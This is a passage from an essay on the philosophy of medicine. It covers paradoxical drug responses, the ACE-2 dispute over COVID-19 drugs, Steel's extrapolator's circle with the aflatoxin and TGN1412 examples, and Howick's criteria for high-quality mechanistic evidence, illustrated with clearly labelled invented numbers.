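Across all participants, the ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 0.85, which does not show any harm to young people. Only 8% of participants were under 25, so the average mostly reflects people aged 25 or older.

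The intervals for the youngest group are wide, and one includes 1, but the trend with age is more convincing. The ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour fell by 2.6% with each year of age, and an earlier FDA analysis of trials in children and adolescents had found almost twice the risk in those taking the drugs. However, most of the events in the adult trials were suicidal thoughts, and only eight people died by suicide.

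Some of this may not count as a paradoxical response. Stone and colleagues found the largest increase among people under 25 who were taking the drugs for psychiatric disorders other than depression. If such a patient becomes suicidal, the drug may have caused a symptom of a condition it normally treats, which would be Hauben and Aronson's second type. But one could also call it a side effect.

*Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium* found a similar pattern in reports about these drugs that the FDA received between 2017 and 2023. The odds that a report involved suicidality were about 3.5 times as high for young adults as for people aged 25 to 64. This is much weaker evidence that the drugs have opposite effects at different ages, because the reports have no placebo group. Young people may be suicidal more often whether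 or not they take the drugs, and the FDA's warnings may have made doctors more likely to report it.

### Hesslow's contraceptive pill

In 1976, the philosopher Germund Hesslow described a case that challenges the theory that a cause must raise the probability of its effect. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, the formation of blood clots inside vessels. But pregnancy also causes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy. Women who take the pill might therefore have fewer clots overall, even though it causes clots in some of them.

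Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the pill directly adds 4 cases of thrombosis a year for every 10,000 women, and that pregnancy adds 20 cases for every 10,000 pregnant women. If *p* is a woman's chance of becoming pregnant without the pill, and the pill prevents every pregnancy, then

change in cases per 10,000 women = 4 − 20*p*.

The pill adds 4 cases when there is no chance of pregnancy and prevents 12 when the chance is 80%. The total effect changes sign when the chance of pregnancy, *p*, is 1/5, although neither mechanism has changed.

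*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) retells the example to show why scientists may care more about the direct effect than the total effect. The direct effect is a stable biological relationship, while the total effect depends on marital status and anything else that affects the chance of pregnancy. Researchers can therefore apply the direct effect to another society more easily.

Which effect matters to a woman depends on what she would do instead. If she would use no contraception, she needs to know the total effect. If she would use an equally reliable method that does not affect clotting, she avoids pregnancy either way, so only the direct effect matters.

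Howick cites Hesslow's paper when he discusses paradoxical responses as a source of unpredictability. But the result in Hesslow's example can occur even if every mechanism behaves predictably and the women's bodies are alike. Anyone who knew the strength of both mechanisms and the chance of pregnancy could calculate it.

### When a minority is susceptible

The same kind of calculation applies when people differ in how they respond. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drug lowers everyone's risk of death by 2 percentage points through one mechanism. Through another, it raises the risk by 12 points, but only in a susceptible share *s* of patients. The average change in risk, in percentage points, is

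12*s* − 2.

The average is zero when *s* = 1/6, or about 17%. Below that share the drug saves lives overall, and above it the drug costs lives:

| Susceptible share | Average change in risk | Result per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.0 points | 20 fewer deaths |
| 10% | −0.8 points | 8 fewer deaths |
| 16.7% | 0 | No change |
| 30% | +1.6 points | 16 more deaths |

These averages hide large differences between patients. If 10% of patients are susceptible, then for every 1,000 patients treated, the drug causes 10 extra deaths among the 100 who are susceptible and prevents 18 among the other 900. If exactly one sixth are susceptible, a trial would on average find no effect, even though the drug changes every patient's risk.

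Knowing both mechanisms is therefore not enough to predict whether the drug will help overall. A doctor also needs to know how strong each one is and what share of patients is susceptible. If the benefit is *b* points and the additional harm in susceptible patients is *h* points, the net effect turns from benefit to harm when the susceptible share exceeds *s* = *b*/*h*. Suppose the benefit is 2 points and laboratory work can only place the harm between 8 and 20 points. The threshold could then be anywhere from 10% to 25%, and for a population with 15% susceptible patients the doctor could not tell whether the drug would save lives.

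If a test could identify the susceptible patients, doctors could give the drug only to the others, and each treated patient's risk would fall by the full 2 points.

### Coronavirus drugs and the ACE-2 dispute

Sometimes the counteracting mechanism is already known. Aronson, Auker‐Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions*, describe how doctors tried mycophenolic acid against MERS, a severe coronavirus disease. In the laboratory, the drug stopped the virus from multiplying and did so better than another proposed treatment. But mycophenolic acid also suppresses the immune system. Researchers later found higher mortality among treated marmosets, monkeys in which MERS closely resembles the human disease. Aronson and colleagues argue that the drug's effect on immunity should have kept it from ever reaching clinical testing.

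During the COVID-19 pandemic, two known mechanisms led to opposite advice about some common blood-pressure drugs. Some of these drugs increase the amount of ACE-2, the protein the virus binds to when it enters cells, so one hypothesis was that they would make the disease worse by giving the virus more places to enter. But ACE-2 also protects the lungs by regulating angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels and promotes inflammation, so another hypothesis was that the drugs would make the disease milder.

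Aronson and colleagues considered the protection of the lungs fairly well established in general, but thought the evidence for it in COVID-19 still needed proper evaluation. They pointed out that both hypotheses could be true. The mechanisms would then probably act in sequence, with more virus entering cells and each infection doing less damage.

If so, the effects would roughly multiply, and a small error about either one could reverse the prediction. If the drugs increased the number of infected cells by 30% and reduced the damage per infected cell by 30%, total damage would fall by 9%, because 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. If they reduced the damage per infected cell by only 20%, total damage would rise by 4%. Nobody knew the real figures this precisely in 2020.

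Two randomized trials published in January 2021 tested whether patients should stop taking the drugs. BRACE CORONA assigned 659 patients hospitalized in Brazil with mild or moderate COVID-19 to stop or continue the drugs for 30 days. REPLACE COVID made a similar comparison with 152 patients in several countries. Neither trial found a significant difference, so patients had no good reason to stop. A later trial, REMAP-CAP, tested whether starting the drugs helped patients who had not been taking them. The drugs probably made outcomes worse for critically ill patients.

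The first two trials answered the practical question without settling the dispute about mechanisms. Perhaps neither mechanism had much effect in these patients, or the two roughly cancelled out. The third result does not show that the virus entered more cells, because blood-pressure drugs can harm critically ill patients in other ways, such as by lowering their blood pressure too far.

### Are mechanisms themselves irregular?

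The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard expected mechanisms to behave with complete regularity. Howick and colleagues quote his claim that once scientists understood that a mite causes the itch of scabies, doctors could cure the disease "always without any exception" by poisoning the mite under the right conditions. Many recent philosophers also include regularity or stability in their accounts of mechanisms.

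Howick and colleagues doubt that this holds for the human body, which is far more complicated than a machine such as a toaster. They suggest that "mechanisms themselves might not behave regularly at all", which is a further problem beyond that of discovering regularities. They regard paradoxical responses as perhaps the best example. If they are right, finding the same mechanism in two groups of patients would not show that it will behave the same way in both.

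One could object that a paradoxical response only shows that something remains undiscovered, because if a drug prevents seizures in one patient and causes them in another, the patients must differ in some relevant way. Howick and colleagues reply that this objection seems to depend on "a determinist metaphysics that requires independent arguments", which is the assumption that the same conditions always produce the same result.

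But a defender of regular mechanisms needs to assume only that the same conditions always produce the same probabilities, not that they always produce the same outcome. If a mechanism causes a seizure in exactly 5% of cases under fixed conditions, doctors can use it to make predictions about groups. Howick gives the example of smoking, which causes lung cancer through a fairly well understood mechanism even though many smokers never get the disease.

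To show that a mechanism is irregular in a stronger sense, a critic would have to show that its probabilities vary when all relevant conditions stay the same. Paradoxical responses alone are not enough, because an undiscovered difference between patients would produce the same observations. Howick and colleagues also mention that one molecule can start different mechanisms depending on its environment in the body. That seems to count against their claim, since such an effect may still be regular, as the heart's response to flecainide may be. Howick was more cautious in 2011, conceding that his problems with mechanisms "may all be epistemological", that is, due to gaps in our knowledge.

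The interneuron explanation of Dravet syndrome supports the objection, because a hidden difference does seem to account for the paradox in that case. This doesn't show that every paradox has such an explanation. *Activity Clamp Provides Insights into Paradoxical Effects of the Anti-Seizure Drug Carbamazepine* describes the causes of carbamazepine's paradoxical effects as unclear, and nobody can know how many explanations remain undiscovered.

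Treating the same people repeatedly partly tests whether paradoxical reactions are random. Benzodiazepines normally calm patients, but they sometimes cause agitation instead. *Hypersensitivity Reactions to Benzodiazepines Used for Perioperative Premedication* reports such reactions in about 0.86% of sedations for endoscopy, and in 30.7% of patients who had reacted that way before. If the reactions were purely random, the second figure would also be about 0.86%. It is about 36 times as high, so some patients are more susceptible than others. Yet most patients with an earlier reaction did not react again, perhaps because they received a different dose, their condition had changed, or chance plays a part. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

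Whether a bad reaction comes from a hidden trait or pure chance makes little difference to a doctor treating a patient today. If 5% of patients will react badly and no test can identify them, the doctor has to assume a 5% risk either way. The distinction matters more for research, because a hidden trait might one day be detectable, as SCN1A mutations now are, while no test could improve on an irreducible probability.

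The most extreme irregularity would also be a problem for evidence-based medicine. If even the probabilities were unstable, doctors could not use a trial to predict what would happen to later patients, however similar they were to those in the trial. Critics who want to rely on trials instead of mechanisms must therefore assume that the body is regular enough for trial results to repeat.

Finding a hidden difference does not guarantee that the next prediction will be right. After researchers linked Dravet syndrome to weak interneurons, doctors generally avoided sodium channel blockers for long-term treatment. But four adults with the syndrome improved on cenobamate, a sodium channel blocker, as Fenske, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Cenobamate in Dravet syndrome with electrophysiologically confirmed SCN1A loss-of-function variants*. Laboratory tests confirmed that all four had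 mutations that impaired a sodium channel. One patient went from five convulsive seizures a week to one every six months.

The study by Fenske and colleagues is weak evidence that cenobamate works in Dravet syndrome, because it included only patients who had responded to the drug and had no control group. One patient later died, probably from his epilepsy. The paper reports that seizures fell by more than 80% in every patient, but one case history describes a fall from eight convulsive seizures a month to three or four, which is closer to half.

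If the benefit is real, the interneuron explanation could still be correct, and doctors may have been wrong to expect the same harm from every drug that blocks sodium channels. Researchers think cenobamate mainly blocks a small sodium current that persists after the main surge and also strengthens inhibition directly. In a laboratory experiment, it did not measurably reduce the main surge. The experiment could not test the persistent current because the solution inside the cells suppressed it.

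## Carrying a result to an untested population

Even after an excellent trial, doctors must decide whether the result holds for people who did not take part. Both the founders of evidence-based medicine and some of its critics have hoped that knowledge of mechanisms could justify extending results to such people.

### Why a trial's average may not apply elsewhere

An average can hide large differences even among the people in the trial, such as when a drug harms a susceptible minority. Howick and colleagues cite a European trial of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. The operation seemed to raise mortality by about 0.5% overall, but Peter Rothwell found that it helped patients whose arteries were severely narrowed.

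Patients outside a trial may differ even more from the average participant. Researchers sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible people, and often report the reasons poorly.

Social circumstances can also change a programme's effect. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a programme that offered extra food, health care and nutrition advice reduced severe malnutrition by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar project in Bangladesh achieved little. The children's biology was probably much the same, but families in Bangladesh often used the food for other members of the household. The project also advised mothers, although men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran some of the households.

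One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott reviews the book with research on language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. He points out that the rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where knowledge is poorest, because people who know little about two populations will know of few differences between them.

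The founding paper of evidence-based medicine warned doctors not to choose treatments on mechanistic grounds alone, but it recommended using mechanisms to apply trial results to untested patients. It called a sound understanding of them "necessary to interpret and apply the results of clinical research", because most patients would not have qualified for the relevant trial. Gordon Guyatt and Paul Glasziou, two leading figures in the movement, gave the example of a trial that excludes everyone over 60. The treatment will probably work for a 61-year-old, since the relevant mechanisms change slowly with age, but it may not work for a 90-year-old. Glasziou also co-wrote, with Howick and others, the paper that disputes how far such reasoning can go.

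Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, dispute some philosophers' view that evidence of mechanisms is indispensable for extrapolation. They discuss a blood-pressure treatment that researchers tested in different ethnic groups because they had evidence that different mechanisms raise blood pressure in those groups. The evidence of mechanisms suggested which groups to compare, but earlier statistics or clinical experience could have done the same, and the evidence about the treatment itself came from the trials' statistics.

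### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest way to use mechanisms is by analogy. If the same mechanisms connect the treatment to the outcome in the people studied and in the target population, the result should hold in both. Steel argues that this simple version faces a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle:

1. To justify carrying a result over, a researcher must know that the relevant mechanisms in the target resemble those in the study population.
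2. To know this, the researcher must know how the mechanisms work in the target.
3. Anyone who knows how the mechanisms work in the target already knows whether the treatment works there.
4. So anyone who could justify carrying the result over no longer needs the original study.

Khosrowi (2019) gives a schematic example in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose that *X* causes *Y* in the study population by way of *Z*. To check that the target has the same mechanism, a researcher finds out whether *X* causes *Z* and *Z* causes *Y* there. If both are true, she already knows that *X* causes *Y* in the target without needing the original study.

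A solution has to show how information about the target population that would not reveal the effect by itself can still be enough to justify carrying the result over. *Models and mechanisms*, an earlier paper that proposed Steel's solution, adds that a solution must also explain how a result can carry over when the two populations differ in ways that affect the outcome.

### Comparative process tracing

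Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out each stage of the mechanism in the study population, from cause to effect. They then compare it with the mechanism in the target population, but only at stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that would make the conclusion false there. Knowledge of related species helps them judge where such differences are likely.

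A late stage can save them many comparisons. Suppose the mechanism is

*C* → *A* → *B* → *E* → *Y*,

where *C* is exposure to a chemical, *Y* is cancer, and every effect of *C* on *Y* has to pass through *E*. Steel calls a stage like *E* a bottleneck. If exposure changes *E* in the target as it does in the study population, any differences at *A* and *B* have not stopped the effect from getting that far. Researchers can then ignore those stages, but they still need a reason to believe that *E* leads to *Y* in the target.

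The method is better at showing that a cause has some effect than at showing how large the effect is. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, note that a precise figure requires a closer match between mechanisms. The method also works only if the mechanism is fairly insensitive to its surroundings and a change in one part does not spread unpredictably to the others.

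### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce on food. In experiments, it caused liver cancer in rats, but adult mice seemed resistant. People who had eaten contaminated food also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, a major cause of the same cancer. Feeding aflatoxin to people in a trial would have been unethical, so researchers needed to know whether humans are more like rats or mice.

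The liver processes aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes convert it into a form that can damage DNA. In phase II, other enzymes neutralize that form. What escapes phase II can bind to DNA, producing lumps called adducts that lead to mutations. Steel's account, which Trott and Howick and colleagues quote at length, compares the three species as follows:

| Stage | Mice | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
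| Phase I produces the harmful form | Yes, at a higher rate | Yes | Yes |
| Phase II neutralizes it | Very effectively | Much less effectively | Much less effectively |
| Mutations follow | Not reported | Yes, in living animals | Yes, in laboratory cells |

Phase I alone would have been a misleading guide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse produces 120 units of the harmful form and neutralizes 99% of it, while a rat produces 100 units and neutralizes 40%. The mouse is left with 1.2 units and the rat with 60, although the mouse looked more vulnerable in phase I. The number of adducts is a better guide because it reflects both phases. Human cells were closer to rat cells in this respect too, so Steel concluded that the rat was the better model.

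Human cells in the laboratory had considerably more adducts than cells in living rats. Steel therefore suggests that the effect in rats may be a lower bound for the effect in people. Trott notes that a sceptic would first want rat cells tested in the laboratory too, since the difference might come from the setting rather than the species.

The conclusion about humans is well supported today. AOP-Wiki, an online collection of the pathways by which chemicals cause harm, describes aflatoxin B1 as causing liver cancer through DNA damage in many species, including humans. This does not show how much comparative process tracing contributed to the conclusion, because researchers also had data on cancer in people.

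### The objections of Howick and colleagues

Howick and colleagues argue that Steel's method does not escape the circle. To show that phase I is similar across the species, Steel cites a study that included humans, and he relies on human data for phase II as well. The critics say researchers no longer needed the rats once they had those data. They also argue that a bottleneck does not help, because a researcher who knows where it is in the target no longer needs to know what happens before it in the study population, and must study the target to find out what happens after it.

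They also ask how anyone can be sure that a supposed bottleneck is one, since the treatment may affect the outcome by another route. Extra heartbeats looked like a bottleneck in CAST, and a researcher who checked only that stage would have found the result she expected.

A trial of the antibody TGN1412 shows the same danger in extrapolating from animals. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes how researchers first tested the antibody on monkeys, whose version of the target receptor matches the human one in the part outside the cell. The monkeys tolerated it well, but six human volunteers then had a catastrophic immune reaction to one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in the monkeys. A likely explanation is that the human cells that drove this reaction carry the receptor, while the equivalent monkey cells do not. The researchers had compared the receptor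 correctly but had missed another way the antibody could act in humans.

Another objection is that scientists usually discover mechanisms in the laboratory, under conditions that exclude as many outside influences as possible. Howick and colleagues question why such findings should apply to ordinary patients more readily than the results of clinical trials do. Their example is St John's wort, whose effect on enzymes in the laboratory did not lead to lower steroid levels in patients. A doctor who uses laboratory findings to extend a trial's result to new patients must therefore also extrapolate from the laboratory to those patients.

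The example shows that this second extrapolation can fail, but not that it usually does. St John's wort lowers the levels of several other drugs in patients, including the transplant drug ciclosporin, as the laboratory findings suggest it would. Howick and colleagues count paradoxical responses as another obstacle.

### Does the circle prove too much?

The weakest premise in the circle is the third, that anyone who knows how the mechanisms work in the target already knows whether the treatment works there. This is true only of someone who knows all the important mechanisms and how strong each one is, and Howick and colleagues themselves argue that doctors rarely know this much. They also object that the study Steel cites as evidence that rats are a better model than mice used only human blood samples and did not examine cancer. But if blood samples cannot show whether people get cancer, they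 do not make the rat experiments redundant.

Howick and colleagues could present this as a dilemma. If the human data are complete, the animal study is redundant, and if they are incomplete, the extrapolation is unjustified. But evidence can make a conclusion more likely without establishing it. Suppose animal experiments and general biology suggest that a chemical is 90% likely to cause cancer in people if they process it as rats do, and 10% likely if they process it as mice do. Researchers initially consider the two possibilities equally likely, so they put the overall chance at 50%. They then run a test on human cells that gives the right answer 90% of the time, and it indicates that people are like rats. The chance that the chemical causes cancer in people is now

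0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The calculation depends on the animal experiments, because without them the test would show how human cells process the chemical but not whether this matters for cancer. The test is also far cheaper than following thousands of people for decades. The calculation answers the charge of circularity, but its numbers are invented, and the 90% depends on how likely it is that humans have some mechanism that rats lack. The TGN1412 trial shows how badly researchers can misjudge that likelihood.

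*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* similarly argues that Howick and colleagues' criticism "overshoots". Researchers who extrapolate have already observed the effect in the study population, so they are not predicting it from mechanisms alone. CAST is therefore an imperfect comparison, because no earlier trial had shown that the drugs saved lives in another group of patients. The paper also describes how weak evidence can combine. A correlation in people may be due to another factor, such as hepatitis B in the aflatoxin case. An animal experiment can rule out such explanations, but only for the animals. If the relevant mechanisms are similar, the experiment makes it more likely that the human correlation is causal too.

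### Testing many species

Researchers can also reduce their dependence on any one comparison by testing several species. Wilde and Parkkinen discuss benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in coal tar and tobacco smoke. Studies of people were too weak to show even a correlation between this chemical and cancer. But it caused cancer in eight animal species, a result that a peculiarity of one species is unlikely to explain. Researchers also found parts of the same mechanism in exposed people, including one of the same DNA adducts in chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers.

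Experts on cancer hazards accepted, partly on these grounds, that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans. No human study had confirmed that conclusion, so their agreement is not an independent check on the method. It is also possible that all eight species lack some protective mechanism that people have.

When a result differs between species, comparing mechanisms can sometimes explain why. Compactin, the first statin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company that discovered it nearly abandoned it. Akira Endo and his colleagues then found that rat livers compensated by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. This suggested that the drug might still work in species that did not compensate in the same way, and it later lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. The finding gave researchers a reason to discount the rat result and test the drug in humans, but it did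 not establish that the drug would work in them.

### Treatments that nobody in the target has received

Khosrowi accepts that comparative process tracing is promising but thinks it has a more limited use than the aflatoxin example suggests. By the time researchers compared rats with humans, many people had already eaten aflatoxin and some had developed liver cancer. The researchers only had to decide whether aflatoxin was one of the causes. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, nobody in the target has received the treatment yet, so observational data from the target cannot show how the mechanism responds to it.

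His example is a programme that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. A survey can't measure what share of nets people in a region hang correctly before anyone there has received a net. Distributing some nets to find out would mean running the programme in the target, which leads back into the circle.

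Researchers can still test parts of the mechanism. They could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask residents how they would use the nets, although people do not always predict their own behaviour well. With a new drug, they can study human cells before anyone takes it. Neither kind of test shows the overall effect, so the original study is still needed.

### Two kinds of stroke, and benoxaprofen

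Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms can help with extrapolation when they are well understood. The first of their two examples is aspirin after a stroke. Aspirin helps patients who have had an ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain, but may harm those who have had a haemorrhagic stroke, in which an artery in the brain bursts. Doctors can tell the two apart with a CT scan and so apply the results of the right trials to each patient.

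This example also counts against the circle objection. The scan gives the doctor information about her patient, the target of the extrapolation. It shows which mechanism has failed, but it cannot show whether aspirin helps after that kind of stroke, so she still needs the trials. In effect, she compares her patient with the trial participants at the stage where a difference would matter most, much as Steel recommends.

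The second example is benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug that worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65. When doctors began prescribing it more widely, it killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people often have reduced liver function. Howick and colleagues think doctors should therefore have suspected a problem.

That judgement benefits from hindsight, since the liver breaks down many drugs that elderly people take safely. But doctors needed only one difference that might matter to have a reason for caution. Perez Gonzalez and Rocca, in *Evidence of biological mechanisms and health predictions*, argue that comparative process tracing is better at finding such a difference than at proving that two mechanisms are alike. Knowing about the liver would not have let doctors predict how many elderly patients would die, but it would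 have given them grounds to start with a lower dose or wait for a trial in older people.

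## Criteria for high-quality mechanistic evidence

Even critics of mechanistic reasoning think it should have made doctors careful with benoxaprofen, so they need a way to tell good mechanistic reasoning from bad. Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson proposed rules for this in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010). They point out that doctors sometimes have to use other evidence because randomized trials can be unavailable, impractical, unethical or unnecessary. They also note that doctors distrust trials that are too small or in which patients knew which treatment they were getting, but do not conclude that all trials are worthless. Using three examples, the three argue that mechanistic reasoning can likewise count as evidence that a treatment works if the chain of inference is "not incomplete" and the reasoner takes potential complexity into account.

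Howick restated the rules a year later as two requirements:

1. The knowledge of mechanisms is not incomplete. Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the intervention with the outcome, and have established how those mechanisms behave under intervention.
2. The reasoner explicitly considers the "probabilistic and complex nature of the mechanisms" before claiming that the treatment benefits patients.

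The completeness requirement rules out reasoning from a mechanism that nobody has observed under treatment, even if researchers understand well how it normally works. The complexity requirement exists because one good pathway from treatment to outcome is not enough if others counteract it. Howick thinks reasoning that meets both requirements can support a claim about a treatment, sometimes without a trial of the outcome in question.

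### Radiotherapy for goitre

A goitre is an enlarged thyroid gland. Large ones can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Howick uses radiotherapy for such goitres as his example of high-quality mechanistic reasoning:

1. Radiotherapy shrinks the goitre.
2. A smaller goitre obstructs the windpipe less.
3. A patient with a less obstructed windpipe breathes more easily.

There was also strong evidence that radiotherapy is generally safe and does not cause paradoxical responses. Howick therefore sees "no obvious gaps" in the reasoning and concludes that doctors could have relied on it. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and in 2008 they reported that the treatment relieved the pressure on the windpipe and helped patients breathe in. Howick finds the result unsurprising and questions whether the trial was ethical.

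But the reasoning also relied on clinical studies. For the claim that radiotherapy shrinks goitres, Howick cites a randomized, double-blind trial of radioactive iodine combined with a hormone meant to improve its effect. He also says comparative clinical studies showed that the treatment causes no paradoxical responses or severe side effects. Only the steps from a smaller goitre to easier breathing come from knowledge of mechanisms, and they involve little more than the mechanics of a tube. Howick presents this as a case where mechanistic reasoning might suffice "without comparative clinical studies", but the only such studies it does without are those that measured breathing.

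Howick mentions in a footnote that radiotherapy makes the thyroid swell briefly, so he claims a benefit only in the longer term. This swelling can't be inferred from the three steps, and even brief swelling could be dangerous for a patient whose windpipe is nearly closed.

The case for radiotherapy for goitre was stronger than the case for antiarrhythmic drugs before CAST. Researchers had confirmed in patients that both treatments changed an intermediate measurement, but the remaining steps were far more certain for radiotherapy, and doctors had better data on its other effects. The comparison suggests that Howick's requirements identify real differences between a good prediction and a bad one, but it is weak evidence that they work in general, because he knew the results of both trials when he chose his examples.

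### Conditions for strong mechanistic reasoning

Howick describes what a reasoner must know, but not which experiments would establish it. Aronson and colleagues are more specific in their 2020 paper on coronavirus treatments. They call mechanistic reasoning strong when researchers have firmly established the key features of the whole complex of mechanisms. The table splits their conditions into individual tests. Aronson and colleagues treat the first four as the core and the rest as ways to strengthen the reasoning further.

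| | Condition | What researchers should show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several systems | Each feature operates in different kinds of relevant cells, tissues or organs in the laboratory, and in living animals of several species |
| 2 | Enhancing and inhibiting | The mechanism exists, strengthening it changes a measurable outcome, and so does weakening or abolishing it |
| 3 | Different methods | These results hold with different ways of intervening, such as several drugs and the deletion of a gene |
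| 4 | Realistic dose-response | The effect varies with the dose, at concentrations that could plausibly occur in the body |
| 5 | Location | The mechanism operates in a known place, and damage there has predictable effects |
| 6 | Time course | Researchers know how the mechanism unfolds over time and whether interventions change this |
| 7 | Predictable variation | Genetic differences, bodily states, diseases and other drugs alter the mechanism in predictable ways |
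| 8 | Stable dose-response | The effect still varies with the dose when such alterations occur |

Each condition guards against a different mistake. If strengthening a mechanism changes the outcome but abolishing it does nothing, the body may have another way to produce the same effect. A drug that blocks a receptor may also have other actions, but these are less likely to explain the result if deleting the receptor's gene has the same effect. Laboratory experiments can use concentrations that no patient could survive. Knowing the time course would have helped doctors judge beta-blockers in heart failure.

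Aronson and colleagues use another MERS treatment to show how demanding the conditions are. Interferon, a protein that the immune system makes against viruses, stopped the MERS virus from multiplying in the laboratory, but only at concentrations too high to achieve in patients. Combined with ribavirin, an antiviral drug, it worked in cells at achievable concentrations, and infected rhesus macaques given both drugs showed signs of recovery.

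However, macaques get only a mild form of MERS, without the severe lung damage that patients suffer. Patients' immune systems may also keep damaging their lungs after the amount of virus has fallen. Aronson and colleagues concluded that a mechanism linking the treatment to recovery in humans was only moderately plausible. They thought evidence from marmosets, which develop a disease much like the human one, would have been far more relevant. Testing in more systems therefore helps only if those systems share whatever makes patients ill.

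The eight conditions all test a mechanism that somebody has already proposed. Aronson and colleagues also want researchers to examine every relevant mechanism together, but this helps only with known mechanisms, such as mycophenolic acid's effect on immunity. Cases are harder when nobody has thought of the mechanism that matters.

### Knowing that nothing is missing

Howick says that no evidence is perfect, and that we should judge mechanistic reasoning by how far it overcomes obvious flaws. He does not ask for proof that an account of a mechanism is complete. He compares his standard to the statistician Ronald Fisher's hypothesis tests and the philosopher Karl Popper's principle of falsification. Popper held that scientists never prove a theory but can keep it while it survives serious attempts to refute it. Similarly, an account would be "not incomplete" if people had looked hard for gaps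 and found none.

How much this is worth depends on how good the search was. Suppose that there is initially a 50% chance that an account omits an important mechanism. Researchers search for one, using a method that would find it 80% of the time if it existed and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that something is missing falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

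If a method would find it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 44%. More experiments on a known pathway are usually this weaker kind of search.

The comparison with trials is least convincing for undiscovered mechanisms. A reader can check a trial report against a list of common flaws, such as patients knowing which treatment they received, but has no such list for finding mechanisms that researchers have missed.

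One better check is whether the known mechanisms explain the size of the effect as well as its direction. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) includes this among the requirements for establishing that a treatment works. The mechanism has to account for the observed correlation, so it must operate in enough people to produce an effect of that size. If the known mechanisms imply that a drug will lower blood pressure by 12 points but it falls by only 7, the account is wrong or incomplete. A match is more reassuring, though two missing mechanisms might cancel each other out.

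Another check is to treat people and watch for anything unexpected. This can reveal a mechanism nobody has imagined, but small studies will miss rare reactions. If a drug causes a paradoxical response in a share *r* of patients, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If the reaction affects 1% of patients, a study of 300 still has about a 5% chance of seeing none. As a rule of thumb, researchers who see no reactions in *n* patients can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

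Both of these checks use data from patients, so the completeness requirement is hard to satisfy through laboratory work alone. This may be why the goitre example depends so much on clinical studies. The requirement is still useful, because those studies need not measure the outcome in question. For example, data on a drug's safety may come from its use against another disease. Doctors can combine this data with a well-understood final step, as Howick does with goitre, and reach a conclusion that no study has tested.

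### A threshold or a matter of degree

Howick says that reasoning that meets both his requirements is of "sufficiently high quality" to support a claim about a treatment, as if reasoning either qualifies or does not. But he also says we should judge reasoning by the extent to which it overcomes its flaws, which is a matter of degree. Aronson and colleagues also lean towards treating quality as a matter of degree, since they list conditions that would make already strong reasoning stronger and call the case for interferon and ribavirin "moderately plausible".

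Judging completeness by degree makes more sense than using a strict threshold when deciding how much to believe a mechanistic account. An account with one doubtful link is better than one with five, even if neither is complete. Whether an account met a strict threshold would also depend on what people knew at the time, because a gap is obvious only to people who know enough to notice it. Doctors may once have seen no obvious gap in the case for bloodletting.

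For deciding what to do, however, a doctor does need a threshold, and it should depend on the stakes. If a treatment brings a benefit *B* when the reasoning is right and a harm *H* when it is wrong, treating is better than doing nothing if the probability *p* that the reasoning is right satisfies

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

The required probability is 20% if the harm is a quarter of the benefit, and 80% if the harm is four times the benefit. The same mechanistic evidence could therefore justify a harmless treatment for a fatal disease but be far too weak to justify a risky drug for people with mild symptoms.

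Regulators already lower the threshold for some rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for an ordinary trial. RAPS's *Experts discusses need to modernize evidentiary models in rare diseases* reports Pitts and colleagues' argument that scientific understanding should count for more in such cases. They point to the FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework, which they say lets mechanistic understanding support confidence in a treatment. Other evidence under the framework includes signs that the drug has reached its target, changes in biological measurements, and knowledge of how the disease progresses untreated. Even this framework uses patient data as well as mechanisms.

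### Are only easy cases good enough?

A critic could say that the requirements admit only trivial cases, such as removing pressure from a windpipe to help a patient breathe. Researchers understand the chemistry of most drugs much less well, and Howick himself says there is "much to stand in the way" of high-quality mechanistic reasoning. Parkkinen and colleagues, who want medicine to take mechanisms more seriously, say mechanistic studies alone are not normally enough to justify a treatment.

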